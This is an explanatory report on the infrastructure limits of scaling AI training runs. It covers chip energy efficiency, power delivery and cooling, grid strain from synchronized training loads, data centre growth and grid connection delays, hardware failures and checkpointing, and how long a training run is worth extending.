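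Estimates of efficiency growth depend on which chips they include. The estimate of 28% a year in Epoch AI's 2024 report covers 2010 to 2024. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers only the best accelerators, whose 16-bit FLOP/s per watt doubled every two years. A later forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, is 26% a year for a broader set of chips.

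In one recent step, from the H100 to the GB200 about two years later, energy efficiency grew just over 20% a year, slower than either trend. At 16 bits, an H100 performs 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt. A GB200 performs about 2.5 quadrillion FLOP/s on up to 1,200 watts, or 2.1 trillion per watt.

None of these rates comes close to the growth of training compute:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

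| Efficiency per year | Power per year, same run length | Power per year, runs 20% longer each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28× | 3.1× | 2.6× |
| 1.40× | 2.9× | 2.4× |

The table assumes that compute quadruples each year. Lower precision also reduces the power needed, but if halving the bits doubled efficiency, it would offset only about seven months of growth in power at 3.1-fold a year. Epoch AI and EPRI found that the power of frontier training runs had grown more slowly than that, at 2.2-fold a year, partly because runs were getting longer. They expect it to grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year from now on.

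Chips could become much more energy-efficient before reaching physical limits. Landauer's limit says that erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least kT × ln 2, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP. Even if each FLOP erased a thousand bits, that is over 200,000 times the minimum. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, closing the gap would take 37 years.

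Ordinary circuits will run into trouble long before that, because the same problems that ended Dennard scaling keep their supply voltage from falling much further. Designers can still save electricity by spreading the work over more silicon at a slower clock, but that costs more in chips and packaging.

### More than a thousand amperes into one chip

Electrical power is voltage times current. With the voltage stuck a little below 1 volt, every additional watt requires more current. A chip that uses 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts needs 1,250 amperes, about six times what the main breaker of a typical American house allows. The wiring turns some of that power into heat before it reaches the transistors:

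power lost = current² × resistance

Suppose the path from the voltage regulators to the transistors has a resistance of 50 millionths of an ohm. A current of 1,000 amperes then wastes 50 watts, and a current of 2,000 amperes wastes 200 watts. At a fixed voltage, doubling the chip's power therefore quadruples the loss and doubles the share of power wasted.

The current also changes as circuits start and stop, which makes the voltage at the transistors fluctuate. If it dips too low, the transistors switch too slowly and the chip makes errors. Designers add a safety margin to the supply voltage to prevent this. Since switching energy grows with the square of the voltage, a 5% margin adds about 10% to the power.

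The best remedy is to shorten or thicken the path. Server makers place the regulators as close to the chip as they can, so the large, low-voltage current travels only a few centimetres. Inside the chip, power has traditionally come down through the same stack of wiring layers as the signals, and the wires get finer and more resistive towards the transistors. Back-side power delivery moves the power wires to the back of the silicon, where they can be thick and direct, and leaves the front for signals.

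Intel uses this method in its 18A process, and TSMC has announced it for its A16 process. The manufacturer has to grind away almost all the silicon behind the transistors and line up the new wires with structures a few nanometres wide. Thinner silicon spreads heat less well, so hot spots get hotter. Moving the power wires also gives only a limited gain.

### Cooling and wiring a rack

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. The 32 GPUs in a rack of four H100 servers use up to 22 kilowatts (kW). The 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack use up to 86 kW, and the whole rack uses about 120 kW. To remove 120 kW of heat with air that warms by 10°C, fans would have to move about 10 cubic metres of air a second through a cabinet the size of a large fridge. With water that warms by the same amount, about 3 litres a second is enough.

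This is why the newest racks use liquid cooling. In a typical system, coolant flows through metal plates that absorb the servers' heat, then passes the heat to a separate stream of water that releases it outdoors (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*).

Better cooling can't save much more electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes that at peak times a data centre run by a large cloud company needs 1.2 times the power of its computing equipment. Even if cooling and power distribution used no power, the site would need only a sixth less.

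The rack's power budget can also limit the chips. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes how engineers capped each GPU in a 100-megawatt (MW) cluster of GB200s at 1,020 watts to fit the rack's budget. That is 15% below the 1,200-watt maximum, so the same power can supply 18% more GPUs. The cap usually slows each GPU by less than 15%, because a chip is less efficient near its top speed.

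Inside today's racks, copper bars distribute power at around 50 volts. At that voltage, a 120 kW rack needs 2,400 amperes, and a one-megawatt rack would need 20,000. At 800 volts, the one-megawatt rack would need 1,250 amperes. With 16 times less current, the same copper would waste 1/256 as much power, or the designer could use much less copper.

Nvidia is promoting 800-volt direct current for future racks. The site would convert alternating current from the grid once, near the edge of the building, instead of in every rack. The main drawback is safety, because direct current can keep an arc burning across the gap when a switch opens. Alternating current drops to zero over a hundred times a second, which helps the switch break the circuit. Operators therefore need new breakers, connectors and staff training. Nvidia tied the change to its Kyber racks, so the Kyber delay that SemiAnalysis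 reported would probably postpone much of the benefit.

### Why training makes the grid swing

The chips in a large training run pause at the same time to exchange gradients. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's power falls by 80% almost instantly when it stops to communicate. For 50,000 H100s, that is a drop of 28 MW from the GPUs alone, followed by an equally sudden rise.

A grid has to match supply to demand continuously, but power stations can't follow rapid changes. Nvidia says generators need between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden increase. Small mismatches usually do no harm, because the spinning turbines store enough energy to absorb them. The greater danger is that regular changes in load will match a natural frequency of the grid and build up a large oscillation, just as small, well-timed pushes can send a playground swing high.

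Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia measured how the power draw of a real training job varied (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025, *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*). Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. Long transmission lines can resonate below 1 cycle a second, and neighbouring generators at about 1 to 2.5. The shafts of large turbines resonate at about 7 cycles a second and above, and prolonged resonance could crack them.

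In January 2019, a faulty power station in Florida set off oscillations that stopped only after its operators disconnected it. The source of the oscillations was about 200 MW. By comparison, if GPUs use half the power of a one-gigawatt (GW) cluster and all pause together, the cluster's demand swings by about 400 MW. Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025), in *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*, warned that the worst case would be a blackout affecting millions of Americans. That would require an unprotected site and swings that happened to match one of the grid's natural frequencies, but utilities still have to guard against it.

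Choukse and colleagues compared three ways of smoothing the load:

| Method | How it works | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The GPU does unneeded multiplications whenever its real work pauses | Wasted energy, and training slows by less than 5% | A fault in the extra work can crash the training job |
| Smoothing built into the GPU | The chip stays above a minimum power and changes its power gradually | 10.5% more energy in a simulation | Power can still vary by at least 20% of the chip's rating |
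| Storage in the rack | Batteries or capacitors charge during pauses and discharge during calculation | Additional equipment | Covering the start and end of a run would take too much storage |

The 20% variation that remains after the GB200's built-in smoothing is too much if a utility allows a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW. Choukse and colleagues therefore proposed that storage in each rack absorb the swings within a training step, while the GPUs handle the slow rise at the start of a run and the slow fall at the end. A separate monitoring system would watch for dangerous frequencies and, if the other measures failed, throttle the job or disconnect part of it.

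The first two methods waste energy but don't require a larger grid connection, because they fill in the dips without raising the peaks. Rack storage can even lower the peaks.

Operators have since tried some of these ideas. The engineers of the 100 MW cluster removed the training pulses completely with software that can draw up to 800 watts. Built-in smoothing wears out with use. Choukse and colleagues considered its expected life reasonable compared with the five years a GPU typically lasts, but Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts it at only one to two years, depending on usage. Oracle chose software for its existing machines instead. *EasyRider* proposes a rack power supply that turns an 80% drop in power into a gradual change over tens of seconds.

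Power swings look solvable if sites accept using a few per cent more energy or running a few per cent slower. But every site has to meet its own utility's limits, which depend on the nearby lines and generators. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes a lack of real-world data on how these sites' load varies, so utilities have reason to be strict.

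### How large have single sites become?

In November 2026, the largest AI data centre tracked by Epoch AI was Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW for computing equipment. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had about 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824 MW. Epoch AI infers such figures from satellite images, permits and cooling equipment, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

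As of June 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. In September, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reported that the record for power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The ratio of these growth rates implies that computing per watt rose about 43% a year, close to the 40% that Epoch AI measured for leading chips.

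Known projects suggest that growth will slow. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest on Epoch AI's list of planned sites, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. That would be growth of about 1.7-fold a year from New Carlisle's 1,037 MW, instead of 2.3-fold. The list covers only projects already under construction, so a new project could still overtake Fairwater if it were built quickly. But Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) says a typical data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build once it has permits, which leaves little time for that to happen before mid-2028.

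The next table compares forecasts for 2030 with the New Carlisle site, which needs about 1.2 GW including cooling. The last column shows how fast the largest site would have to grow to match each forecast by the end of 2030.

| Forecast for 2030 | Power | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI and EPRI, one training run, low end | 4 GW | 1.35× |
| Epoch AI in 2024, one training run | 6 GW | 1.5× |
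| 2025 study of AI supercomputers | 9 GW | 1.65× |
| Epoch AI and EPRI, one training run, high end | 16 GW | 1.9× |

The 9 GW figure comes from an Epoch AI study that found the power of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year and projected that trend forward. On that trend, the largest system would need roughly 0.6 GW in 2026, so construction is ahead of the forecast. If sites keep growing at the 1.7-fold rate of current plans, the largest will have about 10 GW at the end of 2030. Reaching the high end would require faster growth than those plans show.

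Ostrovsky points out that the largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW. A 10 GW campus would therefore need several large plants, or the developer would have to train across several sites.

A company may also have enough power for a 4 GW run but not want one, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed only a small part of a site like New Carlisle.

### Waiting for the grid

AI companies need power for all their work, not only their largest training run. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI data centres had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. Anthropic said in 2025 that the US AI sector alone would need at least 50 GW by 2028, and Ostrovsky says that need could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues.

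Comparing the growth rates of data centre power and grid capacity can be misleading, because data centres use only a small share of the grid. An analysis by the insurance broker Howden, quoted in *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026), found that power to data centres has grown 19% a year since 2000 and American grid capacity only 2%. But data centres took 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so growth of 19% uses up about 1% of the grid's capacity each year, half of what the grid adds.

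Data centre demand has recently grown much faster, and the grid will find it harder to keep up. Goldman Sachs expects data centres' share of peak summer demand to rise from 5.3% in 2026 to 8.5% in 2027. That is an increase of more than three percentage points in one year, on a grid that has usually grown by 2% a year.

Goldman Sachs had already allowed for delays in this forecast, assuming that only about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year would arrive on time, and 50% of the capacity scheduled for the next two years. In the past, 72% arrived on time. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cited a similar estimate from Sightline Climate, a data company, that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 could be late. American developers completed 2.2 GW in the first quarter, an annual pace of 8.8 GW, barely above the 2025 pace of 8.5 GW. They would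 have to complete another 11.5 GW in the remaining three quarters for Goldman Sachs' forecast to hold.

A new site has to apply for a grid connection, and the grid operator studies whether the grid's lines and power stations can meet the extra demand. ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, was tracking about 226 GW of connection requests from large users in late 2025, up from 63 GW a year earlier, according to Generate Capital's *December 2025 Newsletter* (2025). Data centres accounted for 73% of the requests.

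That queue is about seven times the power that all American data centres used in 2025, so most of it will never be built. Developers apply in several regions and proceed with the best offer. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* gives a better guide to what will be built. It reports that about 600 GW of proposed American projects still lacked a power supply, while 183 GW had signed agreements with utilities. Even speculative requests cause delays, though, because grid operators have to study them before they know which are serious.

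Equipment is also scarce. Business Report says the transformers that connect power stations to the grid take more than three years to arrive on average. Gas turbines are even harder to get, according to *The Great Power Up* by the law firm Foley & Lardner. The turbine shortage affects almost all planned power plants, since S&P Global counts 222 gas plants among the 237 that American power companies plan to build.

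Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own electricity. Ostrovsky reports that xAI got a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days by using gas turbines on the site. But in Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that aggravates lung disease, rose sharply in neighbourhoods near xAI's turbines. Howden calculated that if data centres kept growing at current rates but held their share of the grid at 5%, they would need about 110 GW from other sources by 2030, and thought they were unlikely to get it.

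Batteries can also help by letting a site draw less from the grid when demand peaks, though they don't generate electricity. In March 2026, Michigan regulators approved contracts for nearly 1.4 GW of storage to help power an Oracle data centre, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Opposition from neighbours

Arshad reports that on 3 November 2026 American voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A University of Pennsylvania survey that summer found that 61% of adults, and 70% of those under 30, opposed new data centres in their area. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) cites an estimate from the analytics firm Orennia that the elections put 191 GW of planned capacity at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

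Texas and Georgia are the two states where Goldman Sachs expects new power stations to meet most of the demand. It expects shortages in the Mid-Atlantic, the middle of the country and the Northwest. If local opposition blocks projects in Texas and Georgia, developers can't count on finding spare electricity elsewhere.

Evidence is mixed on the common complaint that data centres raise electricity bills. Arshad describes a study by Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University, which estimated that data centres raised wholesale prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. Wholesale prices make up 30% to 50% of a household bill, so a 20% rise would add at most 10% to the bill. Ostrovsky cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that found lower average retail prices in states where demand had grown. New customers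 share a grid's fixed costs, which can lower prices while the grid has spare capacity, but expanding the grid adds new costs.

Feng and You found that, across the four grids they studied, data centres paid only $3.12 billion (38%) of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs linked to their growth in 2025. AI companies could afford to cover the remaining $5.1 billion. That would address the complaint about electricity bills, but not objections to noise, pollution, water use or AI itself.

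### Is power a wall or a bill?

Many people in the industry expect power to be the first hard limit on AI. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* argues that the crucial measure is "speed-to-power", or how soon a site can get electricity for its chips. In 2025, Anthropic blamed two decades of nearly flat demand for leaving the energy system unprepared for rapid growth. Chips can't run without power, and even a company with unlimited money couldn't get a new transmission line built in a month. Martucci (2026) adds in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that shortages of skilled workers and equipment threaten even projects backed by the largest technology companies.

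Ostrovsky takes the opposite view, arguing that electricity is cheap compared with the chips it runs, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford to power them. High prices also attract new supply. This has already happened quickly in Texas, where peak solar output rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, according to Works in Progress, which credits a market where developers use prices to decide what to build.

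A rough calculation shows why a delay in getting power can matter more than the price of electricity. Suppose an accelerator costs $30,000, lasts five years and needs 1.7 kW, including its share of the building's power. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $1,200 a year, compared with $6,000 a year for the chip. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined annual cost by about 17%. But if the accelerator sits idle for a year waiting for a grid connection, the owner loses $6,000 of its value, which is about what five years of electricity would cost.

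So buyers have good reason to pay almost any price for power that arrives sooner, even if it comes from turbines less efficient than a large power station. They also have reason to use less power when demand peaks. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could accommodate 76 GW of data centres if they cut their yearly energy use by 0.25% at times of peak demand, equivalent to switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. An owner would lose far less from those hours than from a year waiting for a grid connection, although a large site would need to shut down gradually and with enough warning to save its work.

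The cost argument is stronger for a single training run than for the industry. One wealthy company can outbid others for turbines, transformers and the best sites, and the record site has kept doubling in size while many other projects have been late. But if factories can make only so many turbines a year, higher prices determine which companies get them, and the industry's total capacity grows only when manufacturers expand.

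The hardest years for total capacity are likely to be 2027 and 2028, because demand will arrive before most of the new turbines, transformers and lines. Even temporary delays matter, because if planned capacity doubles each year and everything arrives a year late, developers have half the power they expected at any given date.

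## Can a training run outlast its hardware failures?

Even with enough power, a training run needs its chips to work together for weeks or months. A single chip rarely fails, but a large run uses so many that something breaks every few hours, and one fault can stop the whole run.

### Why one fault stops every chip

In ordinary synchronous training, all the chips work on the same step and exchange results before any of them starts the next. If one chip fails, the others wait for results that never arrive. The failed chip may also have held a part of the model that its neighbours lack. Operators usually stop the job, replace the faulty machine and restart every chip from the last saved copy of the model.

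If chips fail independently and at a steady rate, their failure rates add up:

time between failures in the cluster = time between failures of one chip / number of chips

Meta published the best-known data on interruptions to training in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Over 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every 3.1 hours. Faulty GPUs caused about 30% of them, faults in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) 17%, software bugs 13%, and network switches and cables 8%.

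One interruption every 3.1 hours across 16,384 GPUs works out to one per GPU every 5.8 years, counting all causes. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop every 30 minutes, and one of a million every three minutes. Network links alone could cause about as many stops. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each GPU's link lasted five years on average, a 100,000-GPU job would lose its first link in less than half an hour.

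A machine that slows down without failing can also hold up thousands of others, and it is harder to find. *MCCL* cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average.

### How often should a run save its work?

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights and everything else needed to resume training. Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. On average, a failure strikes halfway between two checkpoints, so:

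share of time lost = save time / interval + interval / (2 × time between failures) + restart time / time between failures

A longer interval shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best interval:

best interval = √(2 × save time × time between failures)

This rule dates from 1974, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), and engineers still use it. The developers of Ling-1T, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, derived it again in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) and saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes. That is the best interval for a cluster that fails once a day if each save stops training for 48 seconds.

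The table applies the rule to Llama 3's failure rate, assuming that a restart takes 10 minutes and that each save stops training for 13 seconds. Wan, Liu and colleagues measured the 13-second pause with conventional software on 16,384 GPUs (*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, 2025).

| | 16,384 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs | 1 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
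| Best interval between saves | 9 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Time lost to saving | 2.4% | 6% | 19% |
| Time lost to repeated work | 2.4% | 6% | 19% |
| Time lost to restarts | 5% | 33% | Failures outpace restarts |

The losses in the first column total about 10%, consistent with Meta's report that more than 90% of elapsed time went to useful training. The losses reach 45% with 100,000 GPUs, and with a million, the next failure would usually occur before the job had finished restarting.

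Going from 100,000 to a million GPUs roughly triples the time lost to saving checkpoints and repeating work, because that loss grows with the square root of the failure rate. The time lost to restarts grows tenfold, in proportion to the failure rate. Large clusters therefore need faster restarts even more than faster saves.

### Faster saves and spare machines

Conventional checkpoints go to remote storage, often over a slow network. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, instead copies each GPU's state into the main memory of its server and keeps a backup in the memory of another server, chosen so that losing one group of machines can't destroy both copies. Most of the copying happens while the GPUs calculate, so Wan and colleagues cut the pause in training for each save from 13 seconds to 0.02 seconds. They could save after every training step while slowing training by less than 0.9%.

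If a step takes 20 seconds, a failure then wastes about 10 seconds of work. Even with a failure every three minutes, the run loses about 6% of its time, compared with the 38% shown in the table for saving and repeated work.

Restarts are harder to shorten. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that restarting a whole job at that scale took Meta up to 10 minutes, even after much optimisation. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart can also take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds.

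Finding a replacement machine can delay a restart by up to five minutes, so operators keep spares ready. For a job on 1,024 machines, ByteDance kept four spares with the training software already loaded, enough for 99% of cases in its failure model. This made restarts up to 11 times faster than putting the whole job back in the queue. Some failures don't require a replacement. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs, and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs.

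Spares cost money even when nothing fails. A full system of Google's Ironwood TPUs has 144 blocks of 64 chips. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes running four large jobs on 128 of these blocks and keeping 16 as spares. Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* says customers can end up buying 10–20% more hardware than they need. Effective training time usually doesn't count spares. If a job achieves 97% effective training time but the owner bought 10% more chips as spares, only 88% of the total purchased chip time is useful.

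### Carrying on without the failed part

Data parallelism lets developers avoid most restarts. Each group of chips has a full copy of the model, so if one group fails, the others can continue.

Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 98,000 H100s, divided into 12 groups in four buildings. When they shut down one group, the other 11 stopped exchanging gradients with it and kept training. To rejoin, a repaired group copies the current weights from a healthy one while the others work on the next step. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zero, receives the same total gradient as the other groups and makes the same update, so its weights match theirs again.

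Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at 18 minutes for a cluster of this size. If each failure stops the whole job for 10 minutes, only 8 of every 18 minutes are useful, or 44%. With the new method, they calculate that all training stops for 3 minutes and 11 of the 12 groups work for the other 7:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The 3-minute figure depends on two software fixes that the team had not yet tested at full scale. In the actual test, training stopped for about 3 minutes when the group failed and another 100 seconds when it returned, which would give about 72%. The system that smooths the cluster's power use added a 45-second delay when all the GPUs paused.

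Google already uses a similar method in production. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a local failure delays training by tens of seconds instead of 10 minutes or more, and training continues at about 97% of full speed during the repair.

Researchers at Google have also tried letting the groups run without waiting for each other. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), at each step a central program collects a different twenty-fourth of the weights from whichever groups are available, merges their changes and sends the result back. The researchers simulated 150,000 chips with a failure rate of one per chip per year, almost six times the rate in Meta's Llama 3 training. At Meta's rate, it would take about 870,000 chips to produce as many failures.

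| Method | Useful time, 150,000 simulated chips | Useful time, 2.4 million simulated chips |
|---|---|---|
| Whole job stops | 72% | 18% |
| Job continues without the failed part | 88% | 40% |
| Eight independent groups | 98% | 80% |

These figures assume that reconfiguring the job takes only tens of seconds. The independent groups work from slightly different weights, which could make the finished model worse. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tests when trained with independent groups and frequent simulated failures, compared with 70.1 with ordinary training and no failures. But the largest model in the study had 9 billion parameters, so the method is unproven at frontier scale.

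### What large operators report

Most of the time in large runs has so far been productive. ByteDance reached up to 97% productive time in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Google's report on its first *Gemini* (2023) models says improvements raised that share from 85% to 97% for its largest job. The next table adds the time between failures per chip where the data allow it, assuming eight GPUs per server.

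| Run | Chips | Effective time | Years between failures per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | over 90% | 5.8 |
| ByteDance | 9,600 | up to 97% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 | several pods of 8,960 | 93% | – |
| Meta, reported in 2026 | about 32,000 | 95–97% | 9.5 |
| Meta at larger scale, calculated | 100,000 | 44%, or 80% with the new method | 3.4 |

The last two rows don't fit proportional scaling. At the 32,000-GPU job's failure rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every 50 minutes, but the table lists 18. A job spread over several buildings depends on more network equipment, and a new cluster may contain weak parts that its operators haven't found yet. If either explains the difference, extrapolating from a well-run smaller cluster is too optimistic.

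In *What Comes Next*, the cloud company CoreWeave advertises effective time of up to 98% and a roughly tenfold increase in the time between failures. CoreWeave sells computing time, so it has an interest in favourable figures.

If the share of time a cluster spends training fell from 97% to 80%, its output would drop by about a sixth. With training compute quadrupling every year, growth would make up for that in less than two months. Many current runs lose less than this. About 30,000 H100s would have been enough to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models in 100 days, and at roughly that scale Meta loses only 3–5% of its time.

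### Wrong answers without an error message

In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error, so the fault doesn't stop the job. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes such errors to faults in circuits that a GPU's built-in checks don't cover. The cause is often a manufacturing defect that shows up only under certain conditions or after long stress, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). *LLM-PRISM* (2026) adds that heavy training loads can trigger defects that factory tests miss.

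In synchronous training, the chips add up their gradients and every copy of the model applies the total, so one corrupted value affects every copy. Once the gradients are summed, it is also hard to tell which machine was at fault. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped above 10 million, and engineers had to use the parameters' position in the model to trace the server responsible.

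Other hardware errors corrupt data silently. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) shows that this corruption can look like harmless rounding noise or make the loss diverge. *TrainSDC* (2026) explains that the size of the initial error is a poor guide to the harm, because some large errors fade while other errors bias later updates.

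Frequent checkpoints don't help if they already contain the error. Engineers have to go back to a checkpoint from before the corruption and repeat all the training since then. Meta counted six silent errors in 54 days of training Llama 3, or one every nine days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 GPUs would have one every day and a half. If finding and undoing each one took eight hours, the run would lose more than a fifth of its time.

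Operators look for bad machines by running the same calculation twice and comparing the results, which should match exactly. Altenbernd and colleagues propose watching for suspicious updates and recomputing only the latest step when one appears, a method that worked in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Testing machines separately is less reliable. Wan and colleagues found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of cases.

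Silent errors are hard to forecast because the published counts include only those that someone noticed. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, silent and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, or about one every two days. Per GPU, that is more than twice the rate of silent errors in Llama 3's training run, but the category is broader and detection may have improved. All 37 came from seven servers, so the average rate per chip is also a poor predictor for the next cluster. A cluster without such servers might have almost none of these errors, while a single bad server could disrupt a run repeatedly until engineers find it.

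### Is each chip becoming more reliable?

In Meta's figures, interruptions fell from 3.8 per 1,000 servers a day during Llama 3's training to 2.3 in the 32,000-GPU job, which used the same generation of memory. Failures in the GPUs' computing circuits fell about sevenfold, which Salpekar and colleagues credit to fixing specific faults and quickly isolating bad GPUs. HBM failures fell by only about a fifth per server, so HBM became the largest cause of interruptions, at 23%. Micron was still citing the older figure of 17% in August 2026, according to TrendForce.

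*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Kalbarczyk and Iyer, 2025) studied 1,056 A100s and H100s over two and a half years. An H100 had memory errors 3.2 times as often as an A100, the previous generation. Most of the increase came from the H100 having more memory, since the time between errors per gigabyte was only 24% shorter.

Larger chip packages can reduce interruptions to a training job even if each package fails more often. A GB200 has eight HBM stacks, compared with five in an H100. If each stack failed as often as in Meta's 32,000-GPU job and nothing else became less reliable, a GB200 would have about 14% more interruptions than an H100. But it also does 2.5 times as much arithmetic, so a job of a given size would need fewer chips and have fewer than half as many interruptions.

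The links between chips may be the weak point in that calculation. Patel and Nishball reported in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (August 2025) that nobody had yet completed a frontier-scale run on Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. The copper connections inside the racks remained unreliable even after long testing, and the tools for diagnosing them were poor. Patel and Nishball expected the industry to fix these problems quickly.

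Nvidia has since reported training benchmarks on up to 8,192 GPUs in such racks. Its *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* describes chips that monitor themselves and work around faults, and networks that bypass a broken link within milliseconds. It gives no failure rates, and the two record times it lists at that scale, about two and seven minutes, are far too short to show how often hardware failures would stop a run lasting months.

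## How much growth comes from longer runs, more spending and a larger share of the world's chips?

Developers could train one model for years on a cluster that recovers quickly from failures, but they stop much sooner because a long run falls behind newer methods and chips. Runs have still been getting longer, by about 40% a year on a recent estimate. Leading laboratories have also taken a growing share of the world's AI chips, which made OpenAI's compute grow about a third faster than the world total in 2025. Run length and chip share both have limits, and once laboratories reach them, growth in their compute will depend on how fast the world can pay for new chips and install them.

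### Why a later run can overtake a longer one

Epoch AI's 2024 report estimated that training runs were getting about 20% longer each year. A newer Epoch AI estimate, based on 38 of the largest language models since 2020, is 40%. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a 40% annual increase in run length explains between a fifth and a quarter of that growth, measured in doublings. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs.

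Suppose two developers with equal budgets both want a finished model in December 2028. One buys chips and starts training in December 2026, the other in December 2027. Epoch AI estimates that each year, better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold, and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power. The later developer therefore gets about four times as much useful work from each day of training (3 × 1.35). It trains for half as many days, so it does about twice as much useful work in total.

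Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the best compromise. If the advantage of starting later grows at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that must end on a fixed date achieves:

useful work ∝ L × e^(−g × L)

In the product L × e^(−gL), L is the time spent training, in years, and e^(−gL) is the penalty for starting with older chips and methods. The product is largest when L = 1/g. If the advantage of newer chips and methods grows 4.05-fold a year, then g = ln 4.05 = 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

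| Length of run | Useful work compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

A year is therefore a soft limit. Training for 12 months instead of 8.6 costs only 6%, but the loss grows quickly after that.

The best length for a training run depends on what improves while a developer waits. Sevilla and colleagues, using their 2022 figures, got 3.6 years if only chips improve, 1.2 years if methods improve too, and 6.5 months if the developer's budget also grows. The last figure rises to about 10 months if the developer can add new chips during the run, because there is less reason to wait for a bigger budget. Methods are harder to change during a run. If they improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would fall below six months. Faster research could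 therefore make runs shorter, which would slow the growth of training compute even as models improved faster.

Real developers may not reason this way. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* found that past runs were consistent with all but the shortest of these limits, but that the data didn't support the model of how researchers choose. A defender of the model replied to the post that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the disadvantage of a late release, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold roughly while chips and methods keep improving at recent rates. The model also assumes that developers buy their chips. Those who rent have a reason to wait and then use many more chips for a short time, if enough are available.

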